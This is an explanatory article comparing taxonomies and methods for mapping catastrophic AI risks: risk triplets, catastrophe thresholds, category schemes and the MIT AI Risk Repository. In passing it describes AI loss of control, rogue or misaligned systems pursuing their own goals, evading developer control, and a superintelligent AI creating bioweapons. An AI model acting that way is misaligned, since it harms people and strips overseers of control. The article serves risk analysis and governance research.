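# Taxonomies and mapping methods for catastrophic risks from advanced AI

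## What counts as a hazard, a scenario and a catastrophe

Catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are possible chains of events in which highly capable AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm on a very large scale. Examples include an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone make, and a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Neither has happened on a catastrophic scale, so researchers can't estimate how likely they are by counting past cases. Researchers, companies and governments instead map the risks by listing what could go wrong, sorting the list into categories, tracing how each item might unfold, and asking experts or building models to judge how likely and how bad it would be. Many of these methods, and much of the vocabulary, come from older fields such as nuclear engineering.

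People in those fields never quite agreed on the vocabulary. When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define the word "risk". The committee gave up after four years and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it, as Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997). Aven (2010) collected typical definitions from the literature. Some equate risk with expected loss, others with a combination of an event's probability and its consequences, and others with a list of scenarios. Two people who agree on the facts about an AI model can therefore give different answers about how big the risk is, because they define the word differently.

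### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. They expressed this roughly as risk = hazard / safeguards, so adding safeguards reduces the risk but never brings it to zero. Awareness is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who doesn't.

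A hazard can lead to an event, meaning an occurrence or change in circumstances, which then has harmful consequences. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies this chain to AI. In one of its cases, the hazard is a model with capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For the hazard to lead to the event, somebody must want to do harm, get access to the model, get past its developer's restrictions, and manage all the parts of the task that the model cannot do for them. How many people then suffer depends on factors unrelated to AI, such as how quickly doctors recognise what is happening.

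Chin acknowledges that the choice of which link to label the hazard is partly a matter of judgement. One could equally start from the person with the intent. He picks the capability because it is dual-use (the same knowledge of biology serves medical research) and because AI developers already test for capabilities. This choice can lead people to mistake a capability for the risk itself. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, insist that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves. A model's score on a biology test is only one input to a risk estimate. To estimate deaths from that score, an analyst still needs to know who would use the model, against what target, and by which route.

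International standards also differ on the meaning of "risk". ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many product-safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 31000, a general risk-management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive. Chin adopts the ISO 31000 definition. Touzet and colleagues prefer the Guide 51 definition, arguing that ISO 31000 deals mainly with an organisation's own affairs, whereas the risks of advanced AI extend to society at large. The Guide 51 definition seems better for catastrophic risk, because an AI company could meet all its objectives while people outside the company were harmed.

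### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick's own definition has lasted better than most. To ask about the risk of some course of action, they argued, is to ask three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does go wrong, what are the consequences? Each answer to all three is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* describes a scenario, *p* is its probability and *x* measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of them:

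*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

A scenario is a stated sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. Chin's chain becomes a triplet when an analyst adds a probability and a casualty figure. Kaplan later added that an analyst should begin by clearly describing the "as-planned" scenario, in which nothing goes wrong, because every other scenario departs from it.

In practice, each entry in the list stands for a family of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick's example, "a pipe breaks", covers breaks of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. The families should not overlap, or the analyst will count the same event twice. The analyst also has to choose which scenario in each family to use for the damage figure. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish the worst case that is physically possible, however unlikely, the worst case that a reasonable person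 would find believable, and a reference scenario that represents likely accidents. If an author writes that an AI scenario ends in "many deaths" without specifying which of these they mean, it is hard to compare with other scenarios.

Kaplan and Garrick preferred to describe risk as "probability *and* consequence" because they thought the common shorthand, "probability times consequence", was misleading. A 10% chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both equal one expected death, but hardly anyone would prepare for them in the same way. To show this difference, the analyst orders the scenarios by damage and plots, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. The resulting risk curve starts high on the left, where harms are small, and falls towards the right.

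They considered a single curve insufficient because analysts are rarely sure of it. They proposed a thought experiment in which the same decision plays out many times. The share of runs in which damage exceeds a given level is a frequency, which is a fact about the world. Probability describes the analyst's uncertainty about that frequency. A full statement of risk is then a family of curves, which lets the analyst report, say, 90% confidence that damage above a given level occurs no more often than a given rate. This matters for AI because a bare "5%" could come from someone with strong evidence for 5% or from someone who has almost no idea.

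### Why listing comes first

Risk assessment follows a conventional order. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes identification, in which analysts pinpoint hazards, followed by analysis, in which they judge likelihood and severity. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, continues with evaluation, in which someone decides whether the risk is tolerable, and then treatment. Kaplan and Garrick held that nobody can judge whether a risk is acceptable on its own, because it is acceptable only as part of an option whose costs and benefits compare well with those of the alternatives.

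Identification has to come first because analysts calculate the total expected loss by adding up the scenarios on their list. The expected loss from a single scenario is its probability multiplied by its damage, the formula that TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives to engineering students. If there are two scenarios and the analysts have thought of only one, their total leaves out the expected loss from the other.

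| Scenario | Probability per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Left off | 0.01% | 100 million | 10,000 |

The analysts report 1,000 expected deaths a year, but the true figure is 11,000. If better experts found that the first scenario was twice as likely as the analysts had supposed, the correction would add only a tenth of the missing 10,000 deaths. Their risk curve is worse than their total, because it drops to zero just above 100,000 deaths, in the range that a study of catastrophes is meant to cover.

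Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the large American assessment of nuclear accidents from 1975, complained that its list of scenarios was incomplete. In Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, the critic objects that any real list is finite while the possibilities are infinite, and worries about the scenarios nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and gave two replies. The first is that the alternatives to building reactors also have unlisted scenarios, so incompleteness alone cannot favor one choice over another. That is right, but a new technology probably has more unlisted scenarios than one that people have lived with for a century.

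Their second reply was to add an "other" category to the list for everything nobody has thought of, and to give it a probability like the rest. There is always some evidence about this category, because we know that nothing in it has happened yet. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can use that fact to estimate the category's probability.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much experience it covers. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that unlisted disasters strike once in a hundred years or once in ten thousand. Ten quiet years have a 90% chance of occurring under the first rate and a 99.9% chance under the second, so the analyst should shift only from even odds to about 52 to 48 in favor of the lower rate. If a hundred similar reactors each had ten quiet years, the combined thousand reactor-years without an accident would be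 extremely unlikely under the higher rate and likely under the lower one, which would nearly settle the question. Kaplan and Garrick could pool experience across plants in this way. For a disaster that would strike the whole world, there is only one history to observe, and the most capable AI systems have been part of it for only a few years. The "other" line still belongs on the list, but its probability will rest mostly on judgement.

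### How large is "catastrophic"?

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm above some very high threshold, but definitions set that threshold very differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of 272 AI experts that used a five-level severity scale. For physical harm, the levels were "negligible" (minor injuries at most), "minor" (injuries without loss of life), "substantial" (1 to 99 casualties), "severe" (up to a million deaths) and "catastrophic" (more than a million deaths). SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets a far lower threshold. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (text reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA, 2025).

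| Who set the threshold | People harmed | Other ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to, for example, democracy or privacy |
| Chin | Several million deaths, as an example | Severe disruption of the global social and political order |
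| The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest | About 800 million deaths (a tenth of humanity, within five years) | None |

The highest of these thresholds is 16 million times the lowest. California's low threshold suits the law's purpose, which is to trigger duties for companies before anything enormous happens. The law also narrows the definition in other ways. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes damage that builds up over years from many small causes, however large the total, and harm from information that anyone could have found elsewhere in much the same form. An earlier draft analysed by a committee of the California State Assembly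 set the threshold at 100 people.

Saeri and colleagues also raised their financial threshold for "catastrophic", from $10 billion to $100 billion, after piloting showed that some existing harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. But they left the upper limit for "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. They also warn that the different outcomes that qualify for the top level may not be equally bad; permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The ratio between deaths and financial losses also varies between sets of thresholds. In theirs, the ratio is one death to $100,000 of losses, while in California's it is one death or serious injury to $20 million.

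The
 choice of threshold can greatly change the probability of a catastrophe, even when the probability of each scenario stays the same. If the list includes both scenarios above and only deaths count, the chance of a catastrophe is 1.01% a year under California's threshold, which either scenario meets. It is 0.01% under the Delphi study's threshold, which only the larger scenario meets, and zero under the tournament's, which neither meets.

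In the Delphi study, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates from forecasting tournaments for the same year ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, and they cite their own study's more lenient definition of catastrophe as one reason for the gap.

The definition could account for the whole gap between the Delphi and tournament estimates. If, for illustration, the chance of at least *x* deaths is inversely proportional to the square root of *x*, a 10% chance of a million deaths implies a 0.35% chance of 800 million. If the chance is inversely proportional to *x* itself, the second figure is about 0.01%. So a curve of ordinary shape could bring the Delphi number into the tournament range even if the two groups agreed. But nobody knows the true slope for AI,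 and the studies surveyed different people, three years apart. The Delphi experts could also assign the top level for financial losses or lost liberties, without any deaths. The threshold probably explains a large part of the gap, but we cannot tell how much from these figures.

The time horizon can also affect risk estimates. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it. The two groups' estimates of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points. When the question was broadened to cover major population decline, very low well-being or extinction, and the period was extended to a thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

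### Catastrophic and existential risk

Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Chin treats them as a subset of catastrophic risks. They differ from other catastrophic risks in that humanity could not recover. An event that killed 800 million people would be the worst in recorded history but not necessarily existential, because the more than seven billion survivors might rebuild. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, begins with the definition based on extinction, which makes it fairly clear what would count. "Potential" is harder to define, because deciding whether humanity has lost it requires deciding what a good future would have been.

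The wider definition also means that existential risks may not be a subset of catastrophic ones. If a regime used AI to make its rule permanent and worldwide, many authors would call that existential even if few people were killed. The tournament's threshold would exclude this case because it counts only deaths, and California's might exclude it too. Existential risks are a subset of catastrophic ones only if the threshold for catastrophe covers harms other than death, as the Delphi scale does by including authoritarian lock-in. But the top level of that scale runs from just over a million deaths to an existential threat to humanity, so a 20% probability of "catastrophic" harm doesn't indicate how much of the 20%, if any, is a probability of extinction.

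## Sorting AI risks into categories

A list of scenarios quickly grows too long to work with, so analysts sort it using a taxonomy, a set of categories with rules for assigning risks to them. Researchers have proposed many taxonomies for AI risks without settling on one. Irigoyen and colleagues compared several in 2026. One had 13 categories, including democracy, warfare and harm to non-humans, and another had five, which matched principles of trustworthy AI. Much of the variety comes from differences in purpose. For example, someone deciding when to test a model needs different categories from someone deciding whom to hold responsible.

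### What the main schemes sort by

An early scheme, Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), sorts risks by cause and timing. An AI system may become dangerous because someone makes it so on purpose, because someone makes a mistake, because something in its surroundings alters it, or because it alters itself. Each of these can happen before or after deployment, which gives eight pathways. For example, a programmer might sabotage a system during development, or a hacker might break into a deployed medical system and flip a sign in its objective so that it tries to increase cancer cases. The two pathways for surroundings seem far-fetched, since their examples include an AI program that arrives in a signal from extraterrestrials and a cosmic ray that flips a critical bit. But timing matters when planning checks, because a test before release can find a design mistake but not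 a change that a hacker makes later. The MIT database described in *The AI risk repository* (2024) uses an adapted version of the scheme for one of its two taxonomies.

Turchin and Denkenberger, whose work Chin summarises, sort AI risks by the level of the AI (narrow, young or mature) and by agency, meaning whether the danger comes from people, an AI, the relationship between the two, many agents or no agent. Sorting by level ties each risk to a stage of the technology, which helps in deciding what needs attention now.

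*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts AI risks by accountability, using a decision tree about the people who created the technology. The analyst answers the questions below in order and stops at the first "no".

| Question about the creators | Type if the answer is no | Response that Critch and Russell discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable for the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Regulators who watch how many companies' algorithms interact |
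| Did they expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | Systems that limit their own impact and act more cautiously when many copies are running |
| Did they expect a substantial risk? | 3. Worse than expected | Systems that learn what people want, instead of maximising use |
| Did they intend harm? | 4. Willful indifference | Outside audits, and AI that auditors can interpret |
| Are they mainly state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponization | Released software whose safeguards are hard to strip out |

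Answering "yes" to all five questions gives Type 6, state weaponization, for which they suggest AI tools that help countries negotiate. Their example of Type 1 is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market. No single company caused the crash.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks into four categories by source. Malicious use is intentional. An AI race is structural, because competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems even though none of them wants the result. Organisational risks are accidents, such as a leak from a company with poor security. Rogue AIs are systems that their makers fail to control, so the cause is internal to the technology. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead uses misuse, misalignment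 (an AI pursuing goals that people did not intend) and systemic risks as categories, and treats races and accidents as amplifiers that make every category worse. This seems better for estimating probabilities, because a race does its damage through something else, such as a rushed release, and an analyst who gives the race its own probability may count the same deaths twice. The case for a separate category is stronger when choosing policies, because governments can act on competition directly, for example through treaties.

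The broadest of the current schemes comes from a report that more than 100 experts worked on. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use three categories:

- malicious use, which covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks;
- malfunctions, which cover unreliable systems and loss of control;
- systemic risks, which cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

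The EU uses "systemic" differently, for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The four risks it specifies would all fall under malicious use or malfunctions in this scheme.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sorts risks by how quickly they unfold. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The usual example is a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until it collapses after a triggering event it could otherwise have survived. The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, in which fake content has ruined public debate, AI-run networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before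 2025. None of these is existential alone. The distinction is valuable because many authors treat "social" harms and existential risks separately and never ask whether one could lead to the other. It is harder to apply than it looks, though, because the accumulative path also ends in a sudden event, and someone who studied only the final week might well call the catastrophe decisive.

### Chin's seven dimensions

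Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category, and applies this method to six risks that researchers commonly discuss. CBRN risk and geopolitical risk contrast most sharply, differing on every dimension.

| Dimension | What it records | CBRN | Geopolitical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause harm | Intentional | Unintentional |
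| Competency | Whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Whether the risk comes from humans, AIs or both | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent causes the harm or several interact | Single-agent | Variable |
| Linearity | Whether the path to harm is direct or runs through feedback and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
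| Reach | Whether harm stays with those involved or spills over to others | Internalized | Externalized |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect | First-order | Second-order |

"Variable" means the dimension isn't central to the risk. Each value comes with suggested measures, such as customer identity checks and misuse detection for intentional risks, and capability tests for competent ones. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends methods that examine the whole system, because a fault in one part can spread to others.

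Risks with the same profile can still unfold very differently. Chin notes that nanoweapons would share the profile of CBRN risk but cause harm in a very different way from a pathogen. He therefore adds a pathway for each risk, from hazard to event to consequence.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Model with CBRN capabilities | Release of a CBRN agent | Mass injury and death |
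| Cyber offence | Model with offensive cyber capabilities | Cyberattack | Damaged infrastructure, disrupted supply chains, conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy |
| Environmental risk | Energy-hungry data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
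| Geopolitical risk | Destabilised geopolitical environment | Almost any trigger | International conflict and war |

The pathways show where people could intervene. For sudden loss of control, nearly all the measures come early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research, because little would work afterwards. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is a generally capable AI, which most people want, so the measures come later. They involve managing how society adopts the AI and making sure that people who lose their jobs have enough to live on. The evidence behind the pathways is uneven, since the CBRN pathway draws on studies of biological risk and the pathway for sudden loss of control follows a work of fiction.

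The coding is also open to dispute. Chin codes the reach of CBRN risk as internalized, which he defines as harm falling mainly on those directly involved in the activity. Most victims of an engineered pandemic would have no connection to the model or the attack, so "externalized" fits his definition better. The choice affects his advice, because he lists assessments of the impact on outsiders only under externalized risks. For gradual loss of control, his text gives competency and order as "variable", but his summary table gives them as "competent" and "first-order". Since a single author coded the same risk inconsistently, analysts working separately will surely differ too.

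### One scenario under four schemes

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate malicious use with a scenario much like this one. A company builds an AI model to help design medicines and shares it with approved researchers, but someone leaks it. A small extremist group uses the leaked model to help create a pathogen, releases the pathogen, and millions of people die.

| Scheme | Category | Where the response would focus |
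|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | On purpose, after deployment | Criminal law |
| Critch and Russell | Type 2, 3, 4 or 5 | The company's foresight and motives, or the security of the software |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, following an organisational failure | Access to the model, biosecurity and legal liability |
| Kasirzadeh | Part of an accumulative risk, or not existential at all | Society's ability to absorb the shock |

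Yampolskiy's category is the easiest to identify. He calls a system dangerous "on purpose, after deployment" when someone gives it harmful orders, and even when outsiders free it from a laboratory that never meant to release it. His advice fits this story less well. He thinks little can prevent deliberate harm until the law treats the purposeful creation of malevolent AI as a crime, but the group here misused an AI that a company had built for medicine.

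Under the accountability scheme, the category depends on what the company was thinking. If it regarded the model as a minor research prototype, the case is Type 2. If it expected great benefits and no serious danger, the case is Type 3. If it heard the warnings and carried on for profit, the case is Type 4. Followed strictly, the tree can't lead to Type 5, because the creators meant no harm. Yet Critch and Russell's discussion of Type 5 includes delivery-drone software that someone repurposes to carry explosives, which is very close to this case. The same attack could therefore be Type 2, 3, 4 or arguably 5, which is awkward for anyone counting attacks. A court or regulator might find this sensible, because a company that ignored warnings deserves different treatment from one that had none.

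Hendrycks and colleagues would classify the attack as malicious use, for which they propose stricter limits on access to models with biological capabilities, early detection of pathogens, better protective equipment and legal liability for developers. But the leak is an organisational failure, which calls for audits and information security. They acknowledge that their categories overlap, and give an example involving three of the four, in which a race leads a company to cut spending on security, a leak follows, and the leak leads to malicious use.

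The attack doesn't fit neatly into either of Kasirzadeh's types. Her decisive hypothesis concerns superintelligence, which the group did not have. If humanity recovers, the event isn't existential and falls outside her scheme. In her 2040 scenario, though, AI-assisted bioterrorism is one of the pressures that wear society down. On this view, even a failed attack matters if it damages trust or exhausts hospitals, and a government would spend money on resilience as well as on stopping the attackers.

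### Gaps and overlaps

A good taxonomy should cover every risk (exhaustiveness), put each risk in only one category (exclusivity), and serve a practical purpose (usefulness), but none of the schemes described here meets all three criteria.

Critch and Russell's taxonomy comes closest to being exhaustive. It borrows the logic of fault trees, which safety engineers use to trace how a system can fail. If the branches at each question cover every possible answer, the end points must cover every case. As a precaution, they add Type 1 for harms that have no single responsible creator. In their view, Yampolskiy's scheme misses these harms because it assumes that a system's creators share one intention. Yampolskiy does mention that a group of AIs could be dangerous even if each is safe, but he puts this under systems that alter themselves after deployment, where an analyst would have no reason to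 examine how different companies' products interact.

A set of categories can cover every possible risk without helping anyone list them all. Type 1 covers every harm that nobody in particular caused, but somebody still has to think of those harms. The "other" line in Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios has the same weakness. Some schemes also leave risks out deliberately. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, so they dropped bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. A reader who assumed the three categories were complete would miss Chin's environmental risk.

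The taxonomies do worst on exclusivity. Yampolskiy admits that most of his problems fit several categories and that he put each where it was most likely to occur. Grey and Segerie say that most risks arise from a combination of factors. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort the risks in the MIT database into seven subject categories, and its choices matched the human coding 83% of the time. They found that many of the mismatches were not clearly errors. One entry described an ideal system that somebody uses for a purpose its creators never intended. The human coders had filed it under safety failures and limitations, and the language model under malicious use, which seems at least as reasonable. The 83% figure is an imprecise measure of overlap, since some mismatches were probably mistakes and some of the matched risks may have fitted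 two categories equally well.

An attack using a leaked model can be listed under both malicious use and organisational risk. Listing it twice does no harm if analysts only want ideas for safety measures, and it may even help. But it inflates the total if they are adding up probabilities. If the leak and attack together have a 2% chance of happening, entering 2% under each heading adds 4% to the total.

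A taxonomy can be tidy without being useful. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month, which produces two exhaustive and mutually exclusive categories but teaches nothing. They judge a taxonomy by whether it helps people identify new risks or helpful interventions. Their accountability types, though untidy, do well by that standard because Type 1 draws attention to harms that people would miss if they looked only for a malicious actor or a faulty product.

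### How splitting changes a ranking

The number of categories can change which risk ranks highest. Suppose experts give category A a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and category B an 8% chance. If someone then divides A into three equal parts of 4% each and leaves B whole, B ranks highest.

| Rank | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 12% | B, 8% |
| 2 | B, 8% | A1, A2 and A3, 4% each |

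B is now the "top risk" and each part of A is half as likely as B, even though nothing about the world has changed. (The parts add up to exactly 12% only if no two of them can happen together. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 11.5%, still well above 8%.) Merging categories has the opposite effect, so anyone who wants a risk to rank higher can define it more broadly.

The number of risks in a published scheme depends partly on how finely the scheme divides them. Malicious use is one category in the scheme by Bengio and colleagues, or four if the risks listed under it are counted separately. Similarly, the number of risks that reached a 10% chance of catastrophe in the survey by Saeri and colleagues depends on how they divided risks into 24 kinds. If they had divided some kinds more finely, fewer of the resulting risks might have reached 10%.

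The right ranking depends on what people can do about the risks. If one programme could halve all of A and another, at the same cost, could halve B, the first would remove six percentage points of risk and the second four. A government that followed the split ranking would fund the second programme, even though it removes less risk. But if A1, A2 and A3 each need a separate programme at that same cost, halving any one of them removes only two points, and B should come first. It makes sense to divide a category only when its parts need different responses.

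### Coarse categories, fine ones, or dimensions

Coarse categories are easy to remember and have few boundaries to argue over. They also stay usable as new risks appear. An attack that nobody foresaw will still probably count as malicious use, whereas a list of 24 specific risks may have no place for it. Coarse categories therefore suit a report like the International AI Safety Report, whose readers include ministers from dozens of countries.

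Categories such as malicious use and malfunctions are much too broad for estimating risk. Malicious use includes both blackmail with faked intimate images, which is well documented, and the development of biological weapons, which could kill millions. The two have little in common except that somebody means harm. Malfunctions likewise include both a chatbot's wrong answers and loss of control. A single probability for either category would be nearly meaningless. Narrower categories solve this problem, but they create more boundaries and more gaps, and their rankings depend heavily on how someone drew the lines.

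Chin argues for dimensions because AI changes too quickly, and its risks have too many causes, for fixed categories. He cites psychiatric diagnosis, where researchers combined dimensions with categories because categories alone could not capture complex conditions. Dimensions also help in searching for risks that nobody has listed. Chin's seven dimensions allow 192 combinations, even excluding the value "variable", and he uses only a handful. He codes none of his six risks as "incompetent", meaning that the AI fails at something people rely on it to do. That category would include a system that misreads the sensors of a missile-warning network, which could be catastrophic.

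But dimensions can't fully replace categories. Chin needed six named risks to code in the first place, and a probability for "all non-linear risks" would be no more useful than one for all malicious use. Dimensions seem to work best as labels on individual scenarios. An analyst can record the leaked model and the pathogen as one entry, with one probability, and label it "intentional", "organisational failure" and "after deployment". She can then group the same list by intent, source or timing without counting any deaths twice. If the top-ranked group changes whenever she switches between equally sensible groupings, the ranking came from the categories.

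## Catalogues drawn from published frameworks and recorded incidents

Most analysts start with a hazard catalogue, a list compiled from published work, past incidents or expert workshops. The largest for AI is the MIT AI Risk Repository, described in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery et al., *Patterns*, 2026). The repository has 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks, including those of Yampolskiy, Critch and Russell, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chin.

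### Building the MIT repository

In April 2024 the team searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for documents that classify AI risks. They also followed up citations and asked experts what they had missed. This produced 17,288 documents, too many to read, so two reviewers used software that learns from their decisions and moves the most promising titles to the front of the queue. They stopped after meeting conditions that included 50 irrelevant titles in a row, and never looked at the remaining 9,343 documents. This method can miss relevant documents. The software ranked one of four papers that the team already knew to be important several thousand places down the queue, although a second model found it almost at once.

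The original search yielded 43 frameworks, including nine that experts suggested, and the team has since added 31 that experts and the public recommended. Of the 74 frameworks, 40 came from suggestions and only 21 from the database search, so the contents depend a good deal on who made suggestions. The team excluded documents that were not in English or that covered a single kind of risk or a single industry, so a broad framework that gives engineered pathogens one line would qualify, but a long study of them normally would not.

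Five people then copied out the risks word for word. They included both categories and subcategories, so "Privacy risks" can be one entry and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" another. A risk that ten frameworks mention can appear ten times, so there must be well below 1,725 distinct risks.

Next, one reviewer coded each entry and consulted the team about hard cases. The causal taxonomy, adapted from Yampolskiy's, has three fields. The shares below cover the 1,480 entries with enough information.

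| Field | What it records | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 42%, humans 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Whether the risk occurs before or after deployment | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

"Other" is for entries that are unclear or fit both values. The most common combination is deliberate harm by a person after deployment (18% of entries), followed by unintentional harm by an AI after deployment (14%). Intentional harm by an AI before deployment accounts for less than 2%.

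The domain taxonomy sorts the same entries by type of hazard or harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The team started with the six areas in a taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. They added a seventh, for safety failures, because many entries did not fit the original six.

| Domain | Examples of subdomains | Share of entries | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
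| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination, toxic content | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, cyberattacks and weapons | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of autonomy | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power, competition between developers | 19% | 77% |
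| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals, multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

The domains overlap, so the reviewer assigned each entry to the one that fitted best. The subdomains are also rather coarse for catastrophic risks. One covers malware, autonomous weapons, biological weapons and mass harm in general, while the discrimination and toxicity domain has three subdomains.

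The MIT AI Risk Initiative considers new suggestions twice a year and publishes dated versions, so users need to check which version they have. Its web page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists weapons and cyberattacks as subdomain 4.3 and fraud as 4.2, but the *Patterns* paper reverses these numbers. Merging two datasets by subdomain number could therefore classify biological weapons as fraud.

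### Mentions measure attention

The typical framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of frameworks. The loss of a shared sense of reality appears in 16%, as does AI that performs worse for some groups than others. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, appear in 7%, and the welfare of AI systems appears in 3% (two documents).

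These percentages show how often the documents mention each risk. They don't rank the risks by danger, because the repository has no data on likelihood or severity. Authors borrow from earlier lists, so older concerns gather mentions more easily than new ones. Some research groups also appear more than once, such as Weidinger's, which contributed three of the 74 documents. And many frameworks cover only language models, whose best-known faults are bias and false statements.

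Even as a measure of attention, the results depend on whether one counts entries or frameworks. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of entries and competition between developers only 1%, but 21% of frameworks mention competition, three times as many as mention multi-agent risks. A few documents evidently divided multi-agent risks very finely. If each entry counts equally, frameworks with longer lists have more influence on the totals. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that nine frameworks added about 600 entries in April 2025, while another nine added only about 200 that December.

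The counts are more useful for finding gaps. A company whose own list covers eight subdomains can check whether it has a reason for omitting the other 16. Other researchers have used the taxonomy as a common list. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate its 24 subdomains, and CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a project that applied it to more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents.

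### Lists of risk sources

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for people who write safety standards, compiled with the EU AI Act in mind. It defines a risk source as an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others, and notes that some standards call essentially the same thing a hazard. It covers the development, evaluation and deployment of general-purpose models, along with topics such as deception and cybersecurity, and describes measures for managing the risks. Each item is a short, self-contained description, placed in the public domain so that committees could copy it directly into a standard.

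Some of the risk sources are weaknesses in the safety measures themselves. An inaccurate benchmark, for instance, could lead a company to release a model it should have held back. A list of harms would probably omit such a benchmark because it doesn't hurt anyone directly.

Gipiškis and colleagues intend the list as a checklist for engineers and warn that it is not exhaustive. They don't rank the items, because likelihood and severity depend on the product.

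The MIT team later added this list to their repository, where it covers 20 of the 24 subdomains, more than any other document. Gipiškis and colleagues had noted that their "risk sources" are analogous to the repository's "risks". The repository mixes hazards with harms, since "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" is one subdomain and "environmental harm" is another. That is fine for a search tool, but anyone adding up probabilities across the subdomains would count some catastrophes twice.

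### Incident databases and the AI Model Risk Catalog

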